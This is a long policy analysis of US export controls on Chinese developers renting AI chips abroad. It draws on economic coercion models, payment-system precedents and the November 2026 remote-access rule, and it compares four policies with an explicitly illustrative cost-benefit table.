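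A renter that hides behind an intermediary might worry about having to trust it. An intermediary that controls the account could steal the model or keep the money, and the renter could hardly complain in public. Intermediaries also risk prosecution. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in buying servers, which can carry up to 20 years in prison.

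Each extra arrangement also creates another chance of discovery. If every rental has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, independent of the others, a renter with ten of them has a 40 per cent chance that at least one is exposed. With 64 rentals, the chance is 96 per cent. One discovery need not expose the rest, but it gives investigators a name and a payment to follow. Even fairly poor monitoring may therefore detect the largest projects. A single rental just below the November threshold provides enough compute over several months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. A developer that needed only that one rental would face a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

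## Whether watching and cutting off push a rival to build its own infrastructure

A renter that hides still depends on American chips. If China could make enough good chips of its own, its developers would not need to rent American ones, and the US government could no longer monitor their work or threaten to cut them off. Monitoring and threats may lead China to reach that point sooner. Economists have explained why a country might build an inferior alternative to avoid being watched or cut off, and payment systems provide more than a decade of evidence on whether countries do.

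### Why a country might choose a worse system

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state, the "hegemon", and the countries that use its payment services. First, each government decides whether to subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict the foreign service. The hegemon then makes demands and threatens to exclude any company that refuses. A company gives in only if obeying costs it less than exclusion would, so the hegemon's power is the gap between what the company earns with the service and what it would earn without it.

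A country's own system and the foreign one both work better the more people use them. When the country relies on the foreign system, its own loses users and gets worse, which widens the gap between them. Individual companies ignore this effect because each is too small to change it much, so addressing it is left to governments.

Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year using the hegemon's system. Its own system would bring in $60 billion if every domestic bank used it, but only $40 billion after years of neglect. Once the country depends on the foreign system, the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to $60 billion, leaving it with $40 billion. A government that foresees this will ban the foreign system at the start and keep $60 billion, and the hegemon will get nothing. If the hegemon could bind itself to ask for no more than $20 billion, the country would stay and keep $80 billion,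 and both would be better off.

Clayton and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They describe complete separation as an extreme outcome of their simplest model and expect a milder shift toward separation in practice. They also suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization serve partly as a way for powerful countries to promise restraint.

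The case for US restraint over rented compute is less clear. The hegemon in the example wants concessions, so it loses everything when the country leaves. If the United States mainly wants Chinese developers to have less computing power, it gains something when they switch to worse chips. Restraint makes more sense if the United States wants to keep watching them or to bargain with them later.

China would also have to believe the promise. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and in July agreed to allow them again. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American permission lasts a few months.

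### How much difference a small alternative makes

The model also shows how quickly power falls as other suppliers appear. If the hegemon withdraws one kind of service, the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining foreign suppliers rises like this:

cost after ÷ cost before = (1 ÷ (1 − hegemon's share))^(1 ÷ (elasticity − 1))

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If the elasticity is 2 and a supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to a competitor's, its sales fall by about 2 per cent relative to the competitor's.

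The formula comes from a standard price index, which adds up one term for each supplier, proportional to that supplier's share of spending, and raises the total to the power 1 ÷ (1 − elasticity). Removing a supplier with a 95 per cent share leaves 5 per cent of the total. With an elasticity of 2, the power is −1, so the index rises to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times its old level. Removing a supplier with an 80 per cent share raises it to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times its old level.

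Nobody's total costs rise twentyfold, however. The index covers only the foreign part of one kind of service, and buyers can also turn to suppliers at home. In 2019 the average country in the data spent about 5 per cent of its budget for inputs on financial services, and 17 per cent of that went abroad. If buyers can switch between home and foreign services with an elasticity of 1, the total effect is much smaller:

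| Hegemon's share of foreign services | Cost of foreign services | Total costs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 times as high | up 2.6% |
| 90% | 10 times as high | up 2.0% |
| 80% | 5 times as high | up 1.4% |
| 50% | Twice as high | up 0.6% |

An alternative that grows from 5 to 20 per cent of the market thus nearly halves the damage the hegemon can do. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), a magazine article by the same economists, criticises American policymakers for taking comfort in how small China's financial services still are. It argues that a second provider with 10 per cent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure.

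By the same formula, the United States has much less power over China's computing than over most countries' payments. ChinaTalk's middle estimates imply that rented chips supplied 36 per cent of China's AI computing power in April 2026. With an elasticity of 2, losing them would raise the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.6. If the share was 24 per cent, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the factor would be 1.3.

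These results are rough because they use shares of computing power in place of shares of spending, and the elasticity for AI chips is a guess. The elasticity is probably lower for a huge training run than for running a chatbot, because fewer kinds of chips are suitable. A company like Moonshot, which seems to get at least half its computing power abroad, is more exposed than the country as a whole.

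Still, the formula weakens the argument for holding back, because losing ten points of share matters less when the share is already low. When a hegemon's share falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the factor drops from 20 to 6.7, but a fall from 36 to 26 per cent lowers it only from 1.6 to 1.4. The United States has already lost most of the power that restraint might have preserved, if it ever had that power.

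### Russia, China and Europe try to avoid the hub

Russia began developing SPFS, its own system for messages between banks, in 2014, after Western sanctions over Crimea. SPFS has not become a rival to SWIFT, which has more than 11,000 member institutions. According to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026), SPFS membership fell from 584 institutions in 2024 to 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026.

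Western governments have tried to keep SPFS small. In June 2024 the EU barred European companies operating outside Russia from connecting to it, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could bring sanctions. The fall in membership is consistent with this pressure, though closures and mergers among Russian banks could also explain it.

Clayton and colleagues nevertheless think Russia's preparations worked. They estimate that the United States and its allies supplied about 93 per cent of Russia's imported financial services before 2014 and about 84 per cent afterwards, and that their financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the change in share alone would have cut that power by only about a third. The rest of the fall comes from Russia buying less foreign finance altogether.

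The data are poor. One set of figures shows the allies' share falling, another shows it nearly stable, and Russia's reported imports drop to zero, probably because it stopped reporting them. The paper calls the evidence inconclusive, but the magazine article states much more boldly that Russia had "built enough of an alternative to blunt the weapon's edge".

Russian companies' switch to the yuan after 2022 suggests that Russia reduced its dependence on the West mainly by depending more on China. Its own financial messaging system would not have helped much if no large economy had been willing to trade with Russia.

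China's system is much larger. CIPS, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, has cleared and settled payments in yuan since 2015. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). Xinhua reports that it had 1,853 participants at the end of August, 211 connected directly and the rest through another participant. Nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it in some way.

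But CIPS has not ended China's reliance on SWIFT. FXC Intelligence (2026), a cross-border payments research company, notes that a large proportion of CIPS transactions still use SWIFT for messaging. CIPS is also much smaller than CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars. CIPS averaged about $99 billion a day in May, while CHIPS handles about $1.8 trillion a day.

SWIFT's figures put the yuan's share of global payments below 3 per cent in June 2026, down from a peak of 4.7 per cent in July 2024. The dollar's share was 51 per cent. The governor of China's central bank puts the yuan's share at 6 to 7 per cent once CIPS and transfers inside banks are included (Ding 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*). The governor has an interest in a high number, but SWIFT cannot count payments made outside its network. According to 凤凰网, the Peterson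 Institute, a US think tank, sees the falling share on SWIFT and the record volumes on CIPS as a sign that more yuan payments bypass SWIFT. If so, American officials' ability to monitor payments may be shrinking faster than the SWIFT figures suggest.

A rise in CIPS traffic in early 2026 shows how a threat can push business towards an alternative. Average daily volume reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March, 20 per cent more than a year earlier. FXC Intelligence links the surge to American attacks on Iran, yuan payments for oil and for passage through the Strait of Hormuz, and renewed threats of sanctions against countries that helped Iran. By May the average had dropped to 674 billion yuan, only 5 per cent above the year before, apparently because some users had turned to CIPS only for the emergency.

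China's system for cross-border yuan payments has grown partly because of sanctions, but also because China's trade has expanded. Goldman Sachs estimates that the share of China's goods trade settled in yuan rose from 13 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent. Buying and selling bonds now makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan business. China would have wanted a modern system for these payments even if the United States had never imposed sanctions.

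*China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (Garcia-Herrero, 2026), a brief from the Italian research institute IAI, points out that the yuan makes up only about 2 per cent of official currency reserves, although China produces 19 per cent of world output. It argues that China is building a separate system for using its currency abroad, with Chinese institutions on both sides of many transactions. Such a system can protect China from exclusion without replacing the dollar.

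Europe's attempt to build its own payment channel failed. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, so that European companies could trade with Iran after the American sanctions returned. Under the plan, a European company that owed money to Iran would pay another that Iran owed, so no money would need to move between Europe and Iran.

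INSTEX completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023. Its European owners blamed Iran for obstructing it. But European companies also had little reason to use it, because they still needed the hub for their other payments and the US government could punish them by cutting off their business in America.

### China's chips before and after the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. It created a national semiconductor fund in 2014. The following year its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of supplying 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018, four years before the export controls and seven months before the United States put the company on the Entity List.

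American pressure may have influenced even those early efforts. Snowden's revelations came out in 2013, and in April 2018 a US ban on sales to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE nearly put it out of business. That leaves no clear baseline for measuring how much the controls added.

Some evidence suggests that American chip controls added to China's push to build its own technology. Clayton and colleagues used language models to read earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of how firms responded to foreign pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to the controls by doing more research and development at home. The method picks up threats that never appear in trade figures. But managers may say what investors or officials want to hear, and some of the spending would have happened anyway.

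The offer of H200s in January 2026 is a better test, because Washington loosened its rules and Beijing could have relaxed its own campaign in response. Beijing did not relax it, and Tang and Tran describe reports that the authorities told companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. Two months before the offer, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

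Tang and Tran do not say whether the 70 in the ratio refers to American or Chinese chips. They cite an estimate that the American policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. If buyers had to take 30 Chinese chips with every 70 H200s, a million H200s would require about 430,000 Chinese chips, or nearly a year's production. If they had to take 70 Chinese chips with every 30 H200s, they would need about 2.3 million, more than the factories could supply. Either rule would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market for almost everything they could make.

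If Beijing held back to protect its own industry, it may have decided on self-sufficiency years ago and be following that plan whatever Washington does. In that case, American restraint would never have worked. Or American controls may have convinced Beijing that Washington will take back anything it allows, in which case restraint has come too late.

China wants its own chips but does not yet have enough of them, and Huawei's best is only about half as fast as an H100. Tang and Tran add that the H200 has better software, faster links across large clusters and more performance per watt than Chinese chips, though the gap narrows when engineers tune their programs closely to the Chinese hardware.

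China's chipmakers are held back more by a lack of means than by a lack of motivation. The United States and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips and the fast memory that goes into them. In the economists' model, a government that fears coercion can spend more on its own alternative, but in chipmaking its opponents control some of what it needs to buy. If China is already spending as much as its factories can usefully absorb, a further US threat will lead to few extra chips for several years.

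### Whether renting delays the switch or pays for it

When Chinese companies rent compute abroad, China's domestic chip system decays in the way the model predicts. A Blackwell rented in Malaysia does work that a Chinese chip might otherwise have done, and the money Tencent spends on its contract in Japan will not help Huawei pay for a factory. While engineers write programs for Nvidia's chips, they are also not finding and fixing faults in the software for Chinese ones.

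For now, though, Chinese chipmakers seem to sell all they can produce, so renting takes few sales from them. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power a year. Domestic factories can make 30, other sources provide 25 and rentals another 25, which leaves a shortage of 20. If rentals end, the shortage grows to 45 and the factories still sell 30.

Now suppose that a few years later demand is 120 and the factories can make 80. With 25 units from other sources and 25 from rentals, the factories sell only 70. Ending rentals would let them sell all 80. Renting therefore holds back domestic industry most once that industry is nearly good enough, although the prospect of weaker sales could discourage investment earlier. Beijing can offset much of this effect on investment by promising to buy the chips or ordering companies to buy them.

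Renting also helps developers through the years of shortage. They can train better models, earn money from them and later spend some of it on Chinese chips. Tang and Tran expect H200 purchases to work similarly, as a stopgap while domestic capacity grows. Rentals may suit Beijing even better than purchases, because the foreign chips never enter Chinese data centres and nobody has to remove them afterwards.

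China could rely on rented compute for a long time. The Institute for Progress expected its rentals to nearly triple in 2027 without new restrictions. China would need about two million of Huawei's best chips to replace just the million or so chips it rents now. Developers who planned to expand that much by renting were unlikely to stop voluntarily.

Renting remote compute probably delays China's switch to its own infrastructure a little and makes the switch easier to survive. An early cutoff would increase the pressure on China to build when it is least able to. A late cutoff would hurt China less and help Chinese chipmakers more.

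### What friendly countries do

Some European governments worry about relying on American cloud companies, even though they have no plans to fight the United States. Those worries grew in 2025 after the reports about the International Criminal Court's email. That October the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software.

Europe's cloud market as a whole has hardly shifted towards European providers. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that their share had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then stayed there. Europeans knew about American internet surveillance throughout those years, and about the CLOUD Act from 2018. Customers complained about being watched, but most kept buying from American providers.

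American companies have also adapted. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own management and staff. This may protect customers from some interruptions, but it is less certain to protect them from American demands for data, because the parent company is still American.

Europe's plans for AI computing would reduce its dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chips. In February 2025 the EU announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. No European chip could fill them. If European companies operate these centres, the US government will lose a direct way to get customer records but keep its control over the supply of new chips. It could then find it easier to cut off Europe's computing gradually, by withholding new chips, than to monitor how that computing is used.

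South-East Asia has mostly moved towards American clouds since 2023. Governments there seem to want several suppliers more than a system of their own.

Malaysia has already found it difficult to turn to a second supplier. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI project. Washington had just warned companies about using them, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks within a day or so. The episode shows that a friendly country wanted a second supplier and that the United States can discourage a country from trying one.

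If China does build a large chip industry, these countries will have more choice. This is the main way pressure on one country could weaken American power over others.

### Does being watched make a rival leave sooner?

Tang and Tran suggest that identity checks and other conditions on remote compute access may shorten a foreign country's dependence on that access, which is what makes the conditions effective. Each new layer of monitoring gives the foreign government another reason to worry about espionage and to want computing power it controls. The government imposing the conditions might therefore lose its leverage even if it uses it carefully.

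There is some evidence from China that monitoring pushes a rival to build its own infrastructure. In the summer of 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator mentioned the American proposals, so plans for monitoring gave Beijing an argument against buying the chips. They may not have been its real reason for opposing the purchases, since it also wanted to help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

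In international payments, exclusion has driven countries away from shared systems much more visibly than monitoring has. European banks stayed on SWIFT after learning that the US Treasury was searching its records. Russia started its own messaging system, SPFS, after sanctions and the threat of exclusion from SWIFT. Payments through China's system, CIPS, surged in March 2026 after an attack and new threats of sanctions.

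Europe may be a poor guide to China, because an ally can treat monitoring as a privacy problem, while a rival will see it as preparation for a cutoff or a chance to steal secrets. China's desire to avoid monitoring is almost impossible to separate from its desire to avoid a cutoff, because the government that might monitor it has already withheld chips.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government may also react differently. A company that needs Nvidia's Blackwell chips this year may accept American identity checks if the alternative is a worse model. Some already rent from American providers despite the risk of surveillance. Beijing has to consider what happens if all its companies make the same choice. It can tell them to stop, as it did with purchases of foreign chips, even if they would prefer to continue.

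Even if Tang and Tran are right, the conditions could be worth imposing. Suppose Chinese companies would keep renting for six years if nobody checked their identities, and for five if providers did. Washington would be able to threaten them for one year less, but would gain five years of records. If the checks drove them away after one year, Washington would lose five years of leverage and gain only one year of records, which doesn't seem worth it. China's shortage of chips makes such a sudden departure unlikely in the next few years, unless Beijing orders it.

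Chinese developers that rent US chips will put up with a lot of questions while they have no good alternative, but as Chinese chips improve, those that could manage with Huawei's might leave over a few. The United States therefore has the least to lose from monitoring rules when Chinese developers need its chips most. That need was great from 2022 to 2026, but Washington did not require any monitoring in those years.

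## The policies on offer and the US rule of November 2026

The US government went so long without monitoring Chinese renters partly because BIS had decided that renting out a chip was not an export. In January 2009, it advised that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud fell outside its export regulations. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the user couldn't download it.

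### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export law, so the 2009 opinion did not prevent it, and it would have covered data centres in the United States. The proposed checks resembled those that Heim and Egan had recommended a month earlier. The department never put the proposal into force.

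A year later the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, which it could double through an arrangement with Washington. JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' notes, lists 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. The rule restricted renting by requiring the buyer, for some purchases, to certify that it would not transfer the chips anywhere else, even by renting out access to them. If the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. A Japanese provider that had given this certification could not have rented its chips to Tencent.

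Morrison Foerster recounts that the chip industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress meanwhile considered changing the law. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, complaining that China could "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The House passed it in mid-January 2026 by a majority that Li calls overwhelming in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. In mid-November the Senate was still considering its own version and several related bills.

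Both versions would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled item as well as its shipment. They differ in which services they cover, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS objects that a developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies and runs the training software, and it wants the Senate to add such platforms.

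The House version is much broader. It seems to cover finished software that people use online, so it could also let BIS control access to American AI models. Control over such access became an issue in 2026, when the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. IAPS finds it unclear whether the order covered people who only sent requests to the models. Anthropic shut down access, apparently because it assumed the order did cover them.

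In the same month as the House vote, BIS eased sales of H200s to China and attached conditions, which include know-your-customer checks according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These checks matter for remote use because a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s can rent them out, and knowing the buyer then reveals little about the users. But the chips would be in China under Chinese management, so BIS would have trouble finding out whether anyone was doing the checks.

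### How the November rule works

The November rule mostly leaves the 2009 opinion in place and regulates the chips instead of their rental. A supplier needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip abroad, or to transfer one within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s). In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is very probably true, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

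The countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie counted 22 of these in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The test is where a renter or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai developer counts as Chinese. Suppliers and data centres must also investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, which might catch a company whose registration papers name only Singaporeans.

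A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own sites. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Two unrelated providers would not normally fit that description, so a renter could still split its chips between them and stay below the threshold at each.

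It is less clear whether the rule combines the computing power used by separate customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one place and computing power for "companies" in another. A data centre might have 20 unconnected Chinese customers with 50 H100s each. Each customer is far below the threshold, but together they use 1,000 H100s, or almost 16 million TPP. If the rule counts them together, the provider needs a licence, even though none of these customers could train a leading model in a reasonable time.

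BIS says it will judge applications case by case. But it also states in the rule that the restrictions will "undermine" these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so it may refuse most large developers. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be important for ByteDance and Alibaba, which run huge video and shopping services. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer could switch the same Blackwell chips from recommending videos to training a language model on the same day, and BIS would depend on the provider to notice.

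A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) describes the secretary's discretion over buyers as wide.

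Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this second kind of licence if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption favours American providers in South-East Asia over local ones. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia by filing reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. If the American companies gain business from this, they will hold more of the region's records, which Washington can compel them to produce. American providers still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies in the region.

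The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, so BIS may still change the details.

### Data centres on American soil

The rule almost certainly does not cover data centres in the United States. Its licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A provider that installs a chip in Virginia and rents it to a company in Shanghai does none of these things. The rule's background section refers to data centres "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule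 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the problem as remote computing through data centres "in third countries".

American providers might turn away a Chinese developer that had lost its chips in Malaysia to avoid a scandal, or they might have no chips to spare. If a provider accepts the developer, the US government can demand the records. But the provider has no general duty to report the rental, so the government would first have to know which customer to ask about.

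The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. The Senate version defines remote access as access to a controlled item by a "foreign person of concern" through a cloud infrastructure service. That definition does not require the chip to be abroad.

### What a licence could require

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and it has several precedents for doing so. In October 2024 it extended a programme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that a data centre that met strict physical and cyber security standards could then receive chips under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. When the Trump administration approved large chip exports to the Middle East, it announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis.

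A licence for a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers could therefore require the provider to:

- verify each customer's ultimate owners and refuse those linked to the Chinese military
- report how many chips each customer used every month, and for how many hours
- keep records for inspectors and get approval before letting a customer sublet its chips
- stop service within hours if BIS ordered it to

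The last condition, a stop clause, would go further than these precedents and work much faster than a threat to withhold future chips. A provider that accepted it would have agreed in advance to act at once, although it might still refuse if it thought the rent was worth more than its next chip delivery.

A licence might also make technical monitoring more useful. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from their other computing. If a provider moved its Chinese customers into a separate building, a fast power meter there could identify their large training runs, because their power use would no longer be mixed with other customers'.

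The H200 approvals suggest that BIS might approve fewer chips than an applicant requests instead of refusing the application. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, report figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Across 21 applications, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, twice the reported cap of 75,000 per customer, perhaps because the cap applied to each subsidiary separately.

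BIS has also been lenient with data centres that already had their chips. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-linked companies, but it let bona fide operators of existing data centres keep using their chips until further notice, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It could treat existing rentals as leniently in February, or use the deadline to get concessions from providers.

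### The first two weeks

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that the United States needed no further restrictions on selling older Nvidia chips to China. "Curtailed" was a strong word, since the rule gave existing data centres until February to get a licence.

Global Times reports that China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from a consensus between the two countries' leaders and interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

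Malaysia acted quickly on a narrower request. On 24 November, a day after Washington moved to blacklist Megaspeed, Malaysia's investment agency, Mida, ordered data centre operators to block seven entities on the American blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026). These are presumably the seven companies in the Megaspeed listing. The order is a good sign for American influence over host countries, but blocking seven named companies costs Malaysia little compared with turning away every large Chinese customer.

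### Four policies and their supporters

The rule leaves the US goal unclear. BIS could use its licences to monitor Chinese renters or to refuse nearly all of them, and the government is also offering to sell China older chips.

Open rental gives renters no reason to hide or leave. They sign contracts in their own names, their engineers write programs for American chips, and their rent helps American providers pay for new data centres. The US government can monitor them secretly and still adopt any other policy later. CSET came close to this position in 2023, and the US government followed the policy in practice until November 2026. The Chinese government would presumably like the policy restored. Supporters of open rental have to explain how the US government would get the information, since providers were apparently not sharing it.

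Heim and Egan wanted rental with checks, and RAND's commentary favored it over sales. Under a licensing system, Washington can still distinguish among Chinese customers after the deal is done. It could approve a bank's chatbot, refuse a supplier of the Chinese army, and cut off a developer that lied about its owners. Americans would earn the rent and keep the machines. Renters would also have a reason to behave well, because they would know what conduct would end their access.

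Those who want to deny rentals altogether see little sense in stopping a Blackwell chip at the Chinese border if a developer in Shanghai can rent the same chip in Johor. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. IAPS also wants BIS to be able to keep prohibited users away from the most advanced chips. It estimates that rentals could add at least 60 per cent to China's computing power in 2026. This implies that China has only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources, far fewer than the Institute for Progress counts. Supporters of denial can also point out that monthly reports cannot recover a model that a developer has already copied back to China. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals but would not itself ban them, so legislators who prefer licences and monitoring could also vote for it.

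The Trump administration supports selling China chips that are good but not the best. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased sales in January, it limited both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. It called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Sellers are paid immediately, and an H200 in a Chinese data centre takes the place of a Huawei chip. Brookings made a related argument in 2025, and Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s suggests that it also thinks imports would hurt Huawei.

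### Putting numbers on the choice

The four policies involve the same gains and losses in different amounts, so the choice can be written as a sum:

value of a policy = information gained + value of a later cutoff + revenue − net capability transfer − cost of hastened independence

Net capability transfer is what Chinese developers gain compared with having neither rented nor newly approved chips. It can be split into how many months a policy speeds up China's AI work and how much each of those months harms the United States. By the Institute for Progress's figures, China's rentals were equivalent to roughly five months of growth in its computing power at the end of 2026. Hastened independence is the harm to the United States if China builds its own infrastructure sooner than it would under open rental.

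The values below are invented, apart from the five months, and cover one year in billions of dollars. The revenue figure is at least plausible, since a million H100-equivalents at $3 an hour would bring in about $26 billion a year. Running costs and foreign providers would take much of that, so the table counts $12 billion under open rental. It also assumes that monitoring lets Washington refuse the most worrying customers, which saves one of the five months. The table assigns six months to chip sales because buyers can keep using the chips after the year ends.

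| Policy | Information | Later cutoff | Revenue | Months China gains | Hastened independence | Total if a month costs $2 billion | Total if a month costs $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rental | 1 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 | −23 |
| Licensed and monitored rental | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 9 | −15 |
| Denial of rental | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Sale of chips | 0 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −33 |

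Monitored rental is the best policy and denial the worst if each month costs the United States $2 billion, but denial is the best if each month costs $8 billion. The two policies are equal at $5.75 billion a month, where both are worth −$6 billion.

Changing the other terms has less effect. If the information from monitoring were worth three times as much, the threshold above which denial is the better policy would rise only to $7.25 billion a month. If Washington would never cut anyone off, so that the later cutoff were worth nothing, the threshold would fall to $4.25 billion. Hastened independence could matter more, but its cost under denial would have to reach $15 billion, two and a half times the assumed figure, for monitored rental to match denial at $8 billion a month.

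The value of a later cutoff also depends on the harm per month. The table's figure of $6 billion is what Washington might pay for the chance to change its mind. Suppose the harm is $2 billion a month now, with a 40 per cent chance of rising to $8 billion next year. If it rose, monitored rental would be worth −$21 billion, excluding the $6 billion for a later cutoff, and denial would be worth −$6 billion. Switching to denial would therefore save $15 billion, and a 40 per cent chance of saving that much is worth $6 billion. This assumes that Washington notices the change in time and that the renter has not already taken home what matters. If the harm is already $8 billion a month, there is little point in waiting for a better moment to cut off access.

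Supporters of monitored rental and supporters of denial therefore disagree mainly about net capability transfer, and specifically about how much harm a month of Chinese progress does. They could agree that rentals save China five months and still reach opposite conclusions. Heim and Egan's case for waiting assumed that the government would have some warning before a renter trained a dangerous model. On that assumption, a month of Chinese progress does little harm until the warning arrives. The November rule lists harms that would make a month of progress very damaging, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

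The harm per month can also change. A person could reasonably have supported monitored rental in 2023, when Chinese companies rented little compute and models were weaker, but support denying access now. A month matters more if the leading country needs it to fix weaknesses in its software before a rival's model can find them, and less if the rival's model does nothing that a freely downloadable one could not already do.

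People who prefer selling chips to renting them disagree with RAND mostly about hastened independence. They can argue that monitoring worries Beijing more than ownership does, because chips in a Chinese data centre keep running after a dispute. At $2 billion a month, selling overtakes monitored rental once monitoring costs more than $8 billion in the hastened independence column, four times the table's figure. They may also think that sales of older chips would give China fewer than six months.

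The American combination of selling H200s and restricting rented Blackwells would be easier to explain if selling H200s saved China fewer months than the table's six. At six months, no level of harm justifies the combination, because selling stops being better than denial once the harm reaches $3.5 billion a month, and monitored rental is still well ahead of both at that point. At two months, selling would remain better than denial up to $10.5 billion a month, and the combination would make sense if the harm were between $5.75 billion and $10.5 billion a month. But the chips BIS had approved by May could do nearly as much arithmetic as the million H100-equivalents that China rents, so two months looks too low unless Beijing keeps turning most of the approved chips away. In that case the United States would also earn little of the $14 billion.
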